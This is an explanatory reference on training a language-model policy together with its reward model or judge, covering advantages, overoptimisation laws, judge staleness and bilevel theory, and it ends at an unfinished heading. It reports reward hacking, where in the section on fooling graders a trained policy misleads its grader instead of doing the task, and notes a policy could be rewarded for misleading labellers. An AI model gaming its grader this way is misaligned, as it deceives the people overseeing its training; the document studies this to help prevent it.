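# Training a language model and its judge together

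## What it means to train a policy and its judge together

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The model being trained is called the policy. Its scores often come from a second learned model, called the judge. A judge may be a reward model that outputs a single number, a verifier that estimates whether an answer is correct, or a language model that grades answers against a rubric (a list of weighted criteria written for the prompt).

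In the simplest setup, developers train the judge first, freeze it, and then train the policy against it. In joint training, they keep updating the judge while the policy learns, usually on the policy's latest answers. They do this because the policy's writing changes during training, so a frozen judge ends up scoring text unlike anything it learned from. Its scores can then keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, a failure called overoptimisation. Training the judge on fresh data should prevent this, but it also means that neither model has a fixed target.

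Developers have used this practice on production models. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a judge that the developers updated throughout the policy's training. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the company DeepSeek, one network serves as both policy and judge.

### How scores change a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token it might write next. Training changes these probabilities by changing the model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) puts the main methods into one form. For each token of a sampled answer, they find the change in the weights that would make the token more likely and multiply it by a coefficient, which reinforces the token if it is positive and suppresses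 it if it is negative.

The raw score can serve as the coefficient, but that makes for noisy training, since a score of 0.6 means little until one knows what the policy usually gets on that prompt. Subtracting a baseline removes much of the noise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the dominant algorithm, trains a separate network, the value model, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. An answer with score r then gets the group-relative advantage

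A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.

Suppose the prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened (1869), and the policy writes four answers: "1869", "probably 1869", "I think 1867" and "1859, without a doubt". A sound judge might score them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.224, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely, giving the most weight to the first and last. Real groups are larger (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question), and the algorithm clips its updates to limit how far one batch can move the policy.

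Under this formula, the advantages don't change if the judge adds 0.1 to every score or doubles them all. Only the order and relative spacing of the scores matter, so the judge's scale can drift during training without harm. The division also magnifies near-ties. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so differences that may be only noise in the judge produce a full-sized update. Newer recipes handle the division differently. According to Wang and colleagues, the open model OLMo 3 omits it to avoid amplifying questions that are too easy or too hard, while Mistral's Magistral divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This is called advantage collapse, and both recipes filter out such prompts.

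### What the judge learns, and what holds the policy back

Some tasks need no judge. *Euston* (2026) describes a run in which an 8-billion-parameter model answered mathematical questions with True or False and earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. This reward lacks the nuance a judge could offer, but the model can't raise it with flattering prose.

A request for advice or for a short story has no key to match. There the usual raw material is comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model turns such picks into scores. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b to be σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the judge's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training the judge means minimising

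loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the judge scores the preferred answer one point higher, it gives the person's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the probability is 27%, the loss is 1.31, and training corrects the judge more strongly. Labellers often rank more than two answers at once. Wang and colleagues report that labellers in OpenAI's early pipeline typically ranked between four and nine. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so the judge's scale has no natural zero. That suits the group-relative advantage, which doesn't depend on where zero is either. If the labels are just "right" or "wrong", developers can instead train the judge as a classifier that predicts the probability of "right".

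An outcome reward scores only the finished answer. This is crude for a long mathematics solution, because a correct answer rewards every token in the solution, including those in a mistake that a later mistake happened to cancel. A process reward scores the individual steps, and a judge that gives such scores is called a process reward model. In *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage under process rewards is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps, but not earlier ones.

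Labels for process rewards are hard to produce. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains that either people must mark each step, or developers must estimate each step's worth by sampling about ten times as many rollouts (answers from the current policy). It is also unclear what counts as a correct step, since a wrong turn can help by ruling out a path. This matters for joint training because developers will seldom update a judge whose labels are so hard to get.

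One more ingredient restrains the policy. The KL penalty charges it for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference does. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes β × ln 10, or about 0.09 of a point at the β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Practice varies a good deal. *Euston* used 0.001, Cui and colleagues used zero, and OLMo 3 and Magistral both omit the term.

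The choice of reference model matters, as does β. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes replacing the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves between replacements rather than over the whole run. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) keeps each round's policy near the previous one because the judge learned from the previous policy's rollouts and may be less accurate on text that differs more from them.

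### The loop

In joint training, the policy trains to score well with the judge while the judge trains on the policy's answers. The iterative form of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* is an example. The policy trains for a number of steps against the current reward model. The developers then build a new training set from the policy's latest samples and continue training the reward model on it, mixing in 10% of older data. They reset the KL reference to the current policy before starting the next round.

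*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop for step-scoring judges: generate data, train the judge, use the judge to improve the policy, and collect better data from the improved policy. The new data is better in that the improved policy writes more capable answers, but its mistakes are the ones the last judge missed, and those are harder to label.

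A judge is a model whose score the policy is rewarded for raising. PPO's value model also learns alongside the policy, but it predicts a reward that comes from another source. Poor predictions make learning noisier or slower, whereas a poor judge changes what the policy learns to do. The two are easy to confuse, and the literature uses the word "critic" for both.

Schemes differ in how often they update the judge, and most can be compared by their update ratio, the number of policy updates per judge update. Anthropic's 2022 work is near the slow end. According to Wang and colleagues, the company retrained the judge and policy roughly once a week on fresh human feedback. Schemes that work in alternating stages, such as iterative GRPO, come next. Cui and colleagues update the judge on every batch of rollouts, just before the policy, for a ratio of about one. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards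 Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), which deals with models that produce text by gradual denoising, has a ratio below one because it updates the judge a few times on freshly checked rollouts after each policy update. The ratio doesn't apply to *DeepSeek-V4*, which uses a single network in both roles, so any update to the policy also updates the judge.

### Stable improvement, chasing and shared error

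A pair of models in this loop can end up in three quite different places.

The hoped-for outcome is stable improvement, in which the quality of the policy's output rises on a measure that neither model controls. Suppose the policy writes research summaries and sometimes invents a citation. Labellers mark the invented citations, the judge learns to spot them, and the policy stops producing them. The next batch contains subtler faults, such as citations of real papers that do not support the claim, and the judge learns to spot those in turn.

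*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains an agent together with a critic that comments on the agent's first attempt before it makes a second. Second attempts with comments gained more reward than plain retries on the same budget, and their relative advantage grew late in training. The comparison rules out extra sampling as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the critic gave better advice or the agent got better at using it.

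Chasing means that each model keeps undoing or evading the other's last change, so behaviour cycles without lasting gain. If a judge slightly overrates long answers, for example, the policy learns to pad. The next batch of labels, full of padded answers, trains the judge to mark length down, and the policy becomes terse. The labels then cover answers that omit what the reader needed, so the judge goes back to favouring length and the padding returns. This can happen even when every label is correct, because each batch describes answers the policy is about to stop writing, and the judge overcorrects. How large and how frequent the updates can be before this happens depends on the dynamics of the two learners.

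A shared error is a mistake that the policy makes and the judge rewards, and that further joint training reinforces. In the Suez Canal example, suppose confident answers were more often right in the judge's early data, so the judge favours a confident tone. It gives the emphatic "1859" a score of 0.8, the flat "1869" 0.6, the "probably 1869" 0.4 and the "1867, I think" 0.2. The emphatic wrong answer had an advantage of −1.34 under the sound judge, and it now has +1.34, so the policy learns to write with more emphasis. If the judge's next labels come from its own verdicts, they also rate emphatic answers highly, and the two models settle into agreement. Measured within the loop, this looks much like success, because scores rise and the judge's accuracy on its own labels is excellent.

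### Where the judge's labels come from

Whether a shared error survives depends mostly on where the judge's labels come from. An outside label is a verdict on an answer, produced by neither the policy nor the judge. One outside label marking "1859" as wrong counts against the judge that favours emphasis, and enough such labels will correct that judge. Without outside labels, more frequent updates only entrench the error faster.

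People are the oldest source of feedback for training the judge. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the standard account, in which the reward model trains on human preferences, the policy trains against the reward model, and repeating the cycle yields more data and a better reward model. People can judge almost anything, but they are slow and expensive, and a confident tone can sway them too.

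Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference or run code against tests. They use little enough compute to label every batch, but they cover only tasks with checkable results. *Kimi K2* describes an attempt to extend their use to open-ended prompts, such as creative writing. Rollouts on checkable prompts continuously update the judge, which then compares answers to open-ended prompts against a set of rubrics. The checker's labels help on those prompts only as far as skill at recognising correct mathematics carries over to recognising good prose, which is a much larger assumption than the checker itself requires.

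Ranked reference answers are a third source. Developers collect answers they already know how to rank, such as an expert's above a weak model's, and train the judge to reproduce the ranking. The ranking doesn't depend on the policy or the judge, but it may be of little help in judging the kinds of answers the policy later writes.

Labels can also come from training the judge and the policy against each other. The judge receives a reward for distinguishing the policy's answers from reference answers, or for finding faults in the policy's answers, and the policy receives a reward when the judge fails. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a cooperative version, in which a critic receives a reward when its comments help the current policy revise an answer. A scoring procedure determines that reward by checking, among other things, whether the criticism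 was valid and whether the revision benefited from it, so the quality of the procedure limits what the critic can learn.

Last, the labels may come from the models themselves. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one shared model writes reports and evaluates them, and as evaluator it earns reward for choosing rubrics that give consistent results across reports. Consistency is easy to compute and needs no annotator, but a rubric that rewards emphasis could be just as consistent as one that rewards accuracy. *DeepSeek-V4* is similar but still uses some human labels. It reports robust scoring from a small, diverse set of human annotations, which the model extends to unlabelled tasks with its own reasoning.

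## Deciding whether the judge needs updating

A small flaw in a frozen judge can lead to overoptimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Such a flaw does little harm until training makes apologies common. Whoever runs the training has to estimate how far the policy can move before such flaws outweigh the gains, and whether new labels would help.

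### The 2022 law for a fixed judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its scores counted as true quality, and later work calls such a stand-in a gold judge. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these to train smaller judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each small judge and tracked the gold score. Under reinforcement learning it followed

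R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the improvement over the initial policy and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Roughly, α measures how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β how fast the judge's guidance decays as the answers leave its training data.

With illustrative values of α = 0.7 and β = 0.2, and natural logarithms, the curve's slope, α − β − β log d, reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1) = e^2.5, or about 12.2. True quality peaks there at 2.44. It falls to 2.02 at d = 20, and near d = 33 the policy is no better than when it started. The small judge's score keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d, so the training reward doesn't show where true quality peaks.

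The peak is very sensitive to β. Cutting β by a tenth in the example, to 0.18, moves the peak out to d = 18.0 and raises it to 3.24. In the experiments, β shrank as judges grew, while α hardly changed. Updating the judge could also move the peak out and raise it, if fresh labels keep β low around the policy's current answers. The researchers also extended the law to several rounds of retraining. A KL penalty made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would, so it did not raise the peak.

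### Later tests of the law

Later work supports the rise and fall more strongly than the formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their result, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation does not increase the achievable gain.

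They tested the part of the theory about data with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and small judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest judges, a curve in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99% of the variation in peak quality, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%, so adding more labels of the same kind helps slowly. The theory assumes that nobody chooses comparisons based on the policy's behaviour, so it doesn't cover the labels that joint training collects. The experiments also selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy.

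The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared policies of two sizes and found that both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies of several sizes against a frozen judge that reasons before giving its verdict. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Steps and KL divergence measure training progress differently, so the two findings may be compatible, but a team that moves to a larger policy shouldn't assume that its old stopping point still holds.

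None of this work refits the 2022 formula to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The formula's coefficients describe GPT-3-era models, so it is best treated as a historical result. Gao and colleagues also advised caution in extrapolating, because their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge.

### When the policy learns to fool the grader

Policies have since become strong enough. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the gold-judge design with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, as the gold judge. The researchers used about 164,000 of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 9, to train judges built on Qwen3 models. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, first wrote out an analysis, which they had learned to do by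 imitating the gold judge's analyses. The researchers then froze the judges, trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against them for up to 1,200 steps, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges became severely overoptimised. Most received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall. With reasoning judges, gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

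The answers show that this result is not the success for fixed judges that it appears to be. The researchers inspected 100 outputs from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently got high marks by misleading the grader instead of doing the task. The same trick worked on a grader it had not encountered in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, this small model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

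Refreshing the judge with more labels from gpt-oss-120b would hardly have helped, because gpt-oss-120b also rated these outputs highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the pattern. Checking the judges' accuracy would not have given warning either. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the larger reasoning judge scored 89.3 and a non-reasoning judge supplied with rubrics scored 89.7, yet policies trained with the non-reasoning judge overoptimised in the ordinary way.

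Raychev and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly, but trained worse policies in seven of eight matched settings. Those policies also fell further from their peak by the end of training (130 Elo points on average, against 60). In one run, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. But these reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges trained that way also led to overoptimisation. In both studies, the judge that trained better policies was the one more similar to the gold judge. In Liu's study it had learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning, and in Raychev's it answered directly, as the gold judge did. Part of its advantage may therefore be that it favours similar outputs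 to the gold judge. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of outputs, the direct judges' policies won only 52.5%, too close to half to show which policies were better.

### How quickly judges go stale

A judge can lose accuracy even if nobody trains against it. Singh, Xu and colleagues measured this on competition-style mathematics in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR 2026). They divided nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a mostly newer strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained nine judges on the weak group's answers, one for each combination of three base models and three training recipes. Each judge saw one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. All nine did worse on the strong group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

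Judges trained on the strong group's answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers. Training only to imitate good verdicts gained at most 2.0 points, while the recipes that also used bad verdicts gained at least 4.0. New questions lowered accuracy more than new answers did. Accuracy fell by as much as 10.2 points on questions the judge had not seen in training, so changing the prompts partway through a run may be a better reason to retrain the judge than the policy's progress.

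These losses are modest because no model in the study had learned to exploit the judge. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a policy is optimised against a judge. The policy proposed changes to how small language models are trained. Testing each proposal would have required a full training run, so a frozen GPT-6-sol acted as judge and predicted the gain from records of past experiments in its prompt. In one arm, the 100 starting records never changed. In the other, the researchers periodically tested some of the proposals the judge rated highest and added the measured results to the prompt, which updated the judge without changing its weights.

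With fixed records, the judge picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at step 16 but only 37% at step 128. This was worse than chance, and by then its rewards were, on average, pushing the policy in the wrong direction. The refreshed judge was still right 61% of the time at step 128. One overrated change to an optimiser shows how this happened. The fixed judge predicted a gain from it, but the real result was a clear loss, and the share of such proposals for the model concerned grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the arm with the refreshed judge, the first refresh included the real result, and the share fell to 8%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a milder form of the same contrast. A reward model updated online kept its accuracy during reinforcement learning, while its offline counterpart gradually lost accuracy.

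### Where a frozen judge was enough

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze the value model from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics and used it as the judge for further training. The value model had learned from about 560,000 checked answers. Its ability to rank correct rollouts above incorrect ones did not decline significantly over 310 steps. The resulting policy averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on checked answers throughout, and each training step took 28% less time.

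The result depended a lot on the design of the reward. The researchers corrected the judge's score for a bias against long answers and then reduced it to pass or fail, so the policy gained nothing by raising the score of an answer that already passed. With a continuous score, the policy did better for a while, reaching 29.2% on one competition against 25.0% for training on checked answers, but then lost the gain. With the raw score, it shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps. The judge also failed under a cap of 1,024 tokens, where fewer than 1% of rollouts finished and the text no longer resembled the judge's training data. The starting policy already averaged 40.0%, and a policy that improves by only about one point may not test a judge very hard.

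### The case against updating

Updating the judge changes what the language model is trained toward, so the two may keep adjusting to each other's changes. Alternating their updates isn't enough alone to make training stable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) interleaves reward-model and policy updates and still needed a small positive constant in every reinforcement signal to stop performance from "tanking".

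Based on figures from Liu and colleagues, each retraining of the judge from scratch would add about 10% to 20% to the compute of a full policy run, not counting the cost of labels. Their policy run used 64 GPUs for about 120 hours, or some 7,700 GPU-hours, with half the GPUs serving the judge. Training a reasoning judge took roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours. Continuing to train the old judge takes less compute, and Singh and colleagues found that for two of their three models it came within a point of retraining from scratch.

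Updating the judge also makes scores hard to compare. With a frozen judge, an average score of 0.6 means the same thing at step 100 as at step 900, and in last month's run as in today's. Once the judge changes, a higher score may come from a better policy or a more lenient judge. Re-marking old answers with the new judge only partly fixes this, because in Singh and colleagues' experiments, judges trained on strong answers ranged from 3.3 points less accurate to 2.1 points more accurate than the older judges on weak answers. A team can keep a frozen copy for measurement, though that copy also becomes outdated.

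The most serious objection to updating the judge is that every update lets in bad labels. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents, rather than language models, whose observed reward includes a bonus they can exploit. In one baseline the reward model had to stay frozen, because one that kept training would have learned the bonus. Freezing was enough only where the model already captured the true reward. Even accurate labels can help less than expected if they cover the wrong answers. When Lin and colleagues refreshed their judge with randomly chosen current proposals, the policy's average gain was 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte. The gain was 14.8 with a fixed judge that had the same number of extra records from the start, and 17.1 when the judge was refreshed with the proposals it rated highest.

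### When each choice is reasonable

A fixed judge suits a short run on a stable set of prompts, particularly if the judge was trained on answers similar to the policy's and gives a coarse score. It also suits experiments that compare training methods, where judging every method the same way matters more than a small gain in quality. The judge needs updating if it no longer ranks current rollouts correctly according to outside labels. A few hundred labelled pairs are enough to reveal a serious failure. With 400 pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse like the one Lin and colleagues saw but not the smaller losses in the shelf-life study.

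Updating becomes reasonable when that accuracy is falling, much of the run remains, and someone can label the policy's current answers more reliably than the judge does. The judge can be updated either on a schedule or when needed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes refreshing it with an expert model's grades every few hundred steps, and also waiting for signs of overoptimisation. If the only available labels come from a grader that the policy already fools, a new judge trained on them will have the same weakness. It is then better to stop at an earlier checkpoint and find another source of labels.

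## A small mathematical model of the two learners

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) suggests that retraining the judge in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may resolve overoptimisation, postpone it, or replace it with a recurring cycle. The outcome depends on how each model's update responds to the other's. Most of the relevant theory treats joint training as a two-level problem, in which the solution to one optimisation problem is part of another.

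### The policy leads and the judge follows

Suppose developers retrain the judge to convergence after every change to the policy. The judge then depends entirely on the policy. With θ for the policy's weights and φ for the judge's, the policy's task is to

maximise J(θ, φ\*(θ)), where φ\*(θ) minimises L(θ, φ).

J is the judge's average score minus the KL penalty. L is the judge's training loss, averaged over answers from the policy θ. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what this implies for the policy's update. Changing θ changes the answers the policy writes. It also changes the data the judge learns from, and so the scores the judge will give later. The full gradient has a term for each effect:

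dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ).

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term, because it treats the judge as fixed during each update. The second term, called the steering term, acts like an adjustment to each answer's score. If a padded answer deserves 0.4 and the judge gives it 0.9, training the judge on a correct label will lower the score of that answer and others like it, so the steering term subtracts something from the 0.9 in advance. It adds something to the score of an underrated answer. This assumes that the labels are right. If padding impresses the labeller too, the steering term rewards the policy for misleading the labeller.

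Gauthier and colleagues added an approximate steering term to the training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using a frozen language model in place of human labellers. They compared the result with ordinary training on 817 questions that test truthfulness. When the steering term used the frozen model's actual preferences, the policy trained with it won 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. In practice those preferences are unknown while the policy is choosing its answers, so the researchers also estimated the term from changes in the judge's scores between updates. With the estimated term, the policy won 55% of the comparisons that were not ties, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. This result comes from a single training run and is weak evidence of a benefit.

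They also solve one simple case exactly. The judge scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and in each round the policy moves to the answer with the best score after a penalty for large moves. The judge then learns the true quality of that one answer. But every answer is a multiple of the judge's initial weights, so the labels give information only about how far to go in that direction, and both models stay on that line. The policy settles beyond the best point on the line. Two models can therefore settle on a shared error even with perfect labels, if the policy's answers vary too little to expose it.

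### Three other formulations

*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) puts the levels in the opposite order. The lower level finds the best policy for a given reward function, and the upper level chooses the reward function that best predicts people's preferences between that policy's outputs. The judge's update therefore accounts for how the policy will respond, rather than the other way around as in Gauthier's version. In ordinary joint training, neither update accounts for the other learner's response.

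With a KL penalty, the two levels can collapse into one. The best policy for a judge r has a known formula,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β is the weight of the KL penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r expresses the score difference between two answers in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and Z(x) cancels. Substituting this into the judge's loss leaves a problem about the policy alone. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for ranked lists of answers, much as an earlier method called SAIL did. The attraction is cost: *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) points to the heavy computation needed to solve one optimisation problem inside another. However, the formula assumes that the policy is always the exact optimum for the current judge,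 so it can't describe a policy and judge that have fallen out of step.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat joint training as a contest in which the judge minimises its loss and the policy searches for answers that raise it. They prove that ordinary reward maximisation also raises the judge's loss, but only locally and under conditions that amount to overoptimisation already being under way. In their method, the judge labels an answer as good if it scores above the judge's own estimate of the policy's average, so a low loss shows only that the judge's scores are consistent with its own labels.

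### What the theorems assume

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the reward function no longer help. The average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of reward updates. The proof requires smooth reward functions and policies, step sizes below limits set by that smoothness, and exact first and second derivatives. It also requires the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least proportional to the shortfall from the best achievable value, so a policy can't get stuck on a plateau or at a poor local optimum. In experiments on simulated robots, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods.

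Language models do not come close to meeting these conditions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that the training objective lacks the shape that would guarantee efficient optimisation, so proofs often use a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. A real model shares its weights among all of them, so making one answer more likely changes the probabilities of many others. The paper's analysis also assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps.

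The judge breaks the assumptions too. Gauthier and colleagues' derivation needs the judge's loss to be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. They tested this condition in a simulation with a tiny neural network as judge, and the condition failed at all 81 checkpoints. Their approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one calculated from the full formula, so the method may work even where that condition doesn't hold.

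*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) lists newer algorithms that need weaker assumptions. Some don't require convexity at the lower level, and others run the two learners on separate timescales, so that one nearly converges while the other barely moves. But *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* notes that recent guarantees for two-level training mostly concern local convergence.

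In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that when a model rewards itself, the influence of its starting point fades exponentially as it moves towards internal consistency. This convergence may not rule out a shared error.

### Two equations

A much simpler model can show how the different outcomes arise. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a language model's ability to answer and its ability to check answers with two linked equations, in which the gap between the abilities drives both upward. The curves fit real training runs well. But the researchers assume that both abilities improve, which excludes cycles and shared errors. They also measure ability by the model's uncertainty about its own answers, so a model that became confidently wrong would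 appear to improve.

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its values are chosen for easy arithmetic rather than fitted to any run. Let p be the policy's reliance on a worthless feature such as padding, measured from the reference model's level, and let w be the judge's reward for it. A sound judge has w = 0. At each step,

p′ = p + a(w − kp)

w′ = w + b(sp − gw).

The step sizes a and b set how fast the policy and judge learn. The policy pads more when the judge rewards padding, and the KL penalty pulls it back in proportion to p, with strength k. Gauthier and colleagues derive a pull of this form from the KL penalty for a simple policy with a bell-curve distribution.

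In the judge's equation, s describes how the judge responds to the policy's current behaviour. If s is negative, the judge penalises that behaviour, as when training on a batch full of padded answers makes the judge mark length down too far. If s is positive, the judge learns from the policy's own output and comes to favour whatever is common there. The weight of outside labels, g, pulls w back towards zero. The examples use a = 0.5 and k = 0.2 unless otherwise stated.

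### When the judge pushes back

In this example, s = −1, there are no outside labels (g = 0), and b = 0.3. The policy starts unpadded (p = 0), and the judge starts out overrating padding (w = 1). The policy begins to pad, and p reaches 1.43 at step 4. Meanwhile, the judge's reward for padding falls, and at step 5 it becomes a penalty. The policy is still heavily padded, so the penalty keeps growing. By step 9 the penalty is 1.23, larger than the initial bonus, and the policy has become terser than the reference model. The next swing is larger again. This pattern is called chasing, and an older example is generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a detector of fakes.

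When the two variables cycle, the size of the swings changes at each step by the factor

√((1 − ak)(1 − bg) − abs).

At b = 0.3 the factor is √1.05, or 1.025. Each full cycle takes about 16 steps and is about 50% larger than the last. At b = 0.1 the factor is √0.95, or 0.975, and each cycle is about half the size of the one before. Without outside labels, the swings shrink if b is less than k/|s|, which is 0.2 here. The policy's step size doesn't affect this threshold, because it scales both the push from the judge and the pull of the KL penalty. With outside labels at g = 0.5, the swings at b = 0.3 are multiplied by 0.957 each step, so they shrink. Any g above about 0.19 stops them growing.

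Slowing the judge stops the swings from growing only if the KL pull is lasting. With k = 0 and g = 0, the swings grow at every value of b, and a slower judge only slows the growth. Recipes that omit the KL penalty or keep resetting its reference have no lasting pull. Outside labels must then stop the growth, which requires g to exceed a|s|, or 0.5 in this example.

The closest published result has the same feature. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a policy trained repeatedly on comparisons of its own answers, without a separate judge. In one of their cases, people's preferences among three answers run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If 80% of people hold each preference, the policy oscillates when

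α² + 0.03u² > 1.

Here α is how closely the KL reference follows the current policy, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (fully), and u is the strength of each update multiplied by the share of comparisons that use the policy's own answers. At α = 0.5, oscillation begins once u exceeds 5. At α = 0.9, u = 2.5 is enough, and at α = 1 any update causes oscillation. Chen and colleagues ran their equations on 118 circular sets of preferences built from human ratings, and raising either α or u made the oscillations stronger on average. These were calculations with four candidate answers each, so they do not show how large the effect would be in a trained language model.

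### The order of updates

The two equations update both models at once, each from the other's previous state. They also describe a judge that updates first but learns from labels one policy update old. Fresh labels make chasing less of a danger. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes training in rounds, where the judge first learns from the current policy's answers and the policy then trains against the updated judge. In the small model, this order changes the factor to √((1 − ak)(1 − bg)). Without outside labels, the factor is 0.949 at both b = 0.1 and b = 0.3, so the swings that grew before now shrink.

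This protection weakens when rounds are long. Suppose that in each round the policy trains until the KL pull balances the judge's reward, so p = w/k. With s = −1 and no outside labels, each round multiplies w by 1 − b/k, which here equals 1 − 5b. At b = 0.3 the multiplier is −0.5, so the judge's error changes sign and halves each round. At b = 0.5 it is −1.5, so the judge alternates between overrating and underrating padding, and its error grows by half each round. A judge retrained from scratch on only the newest labels may behave like one with a large b, since nothing holds it near its previous scores.

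### When the judge learns from the policy

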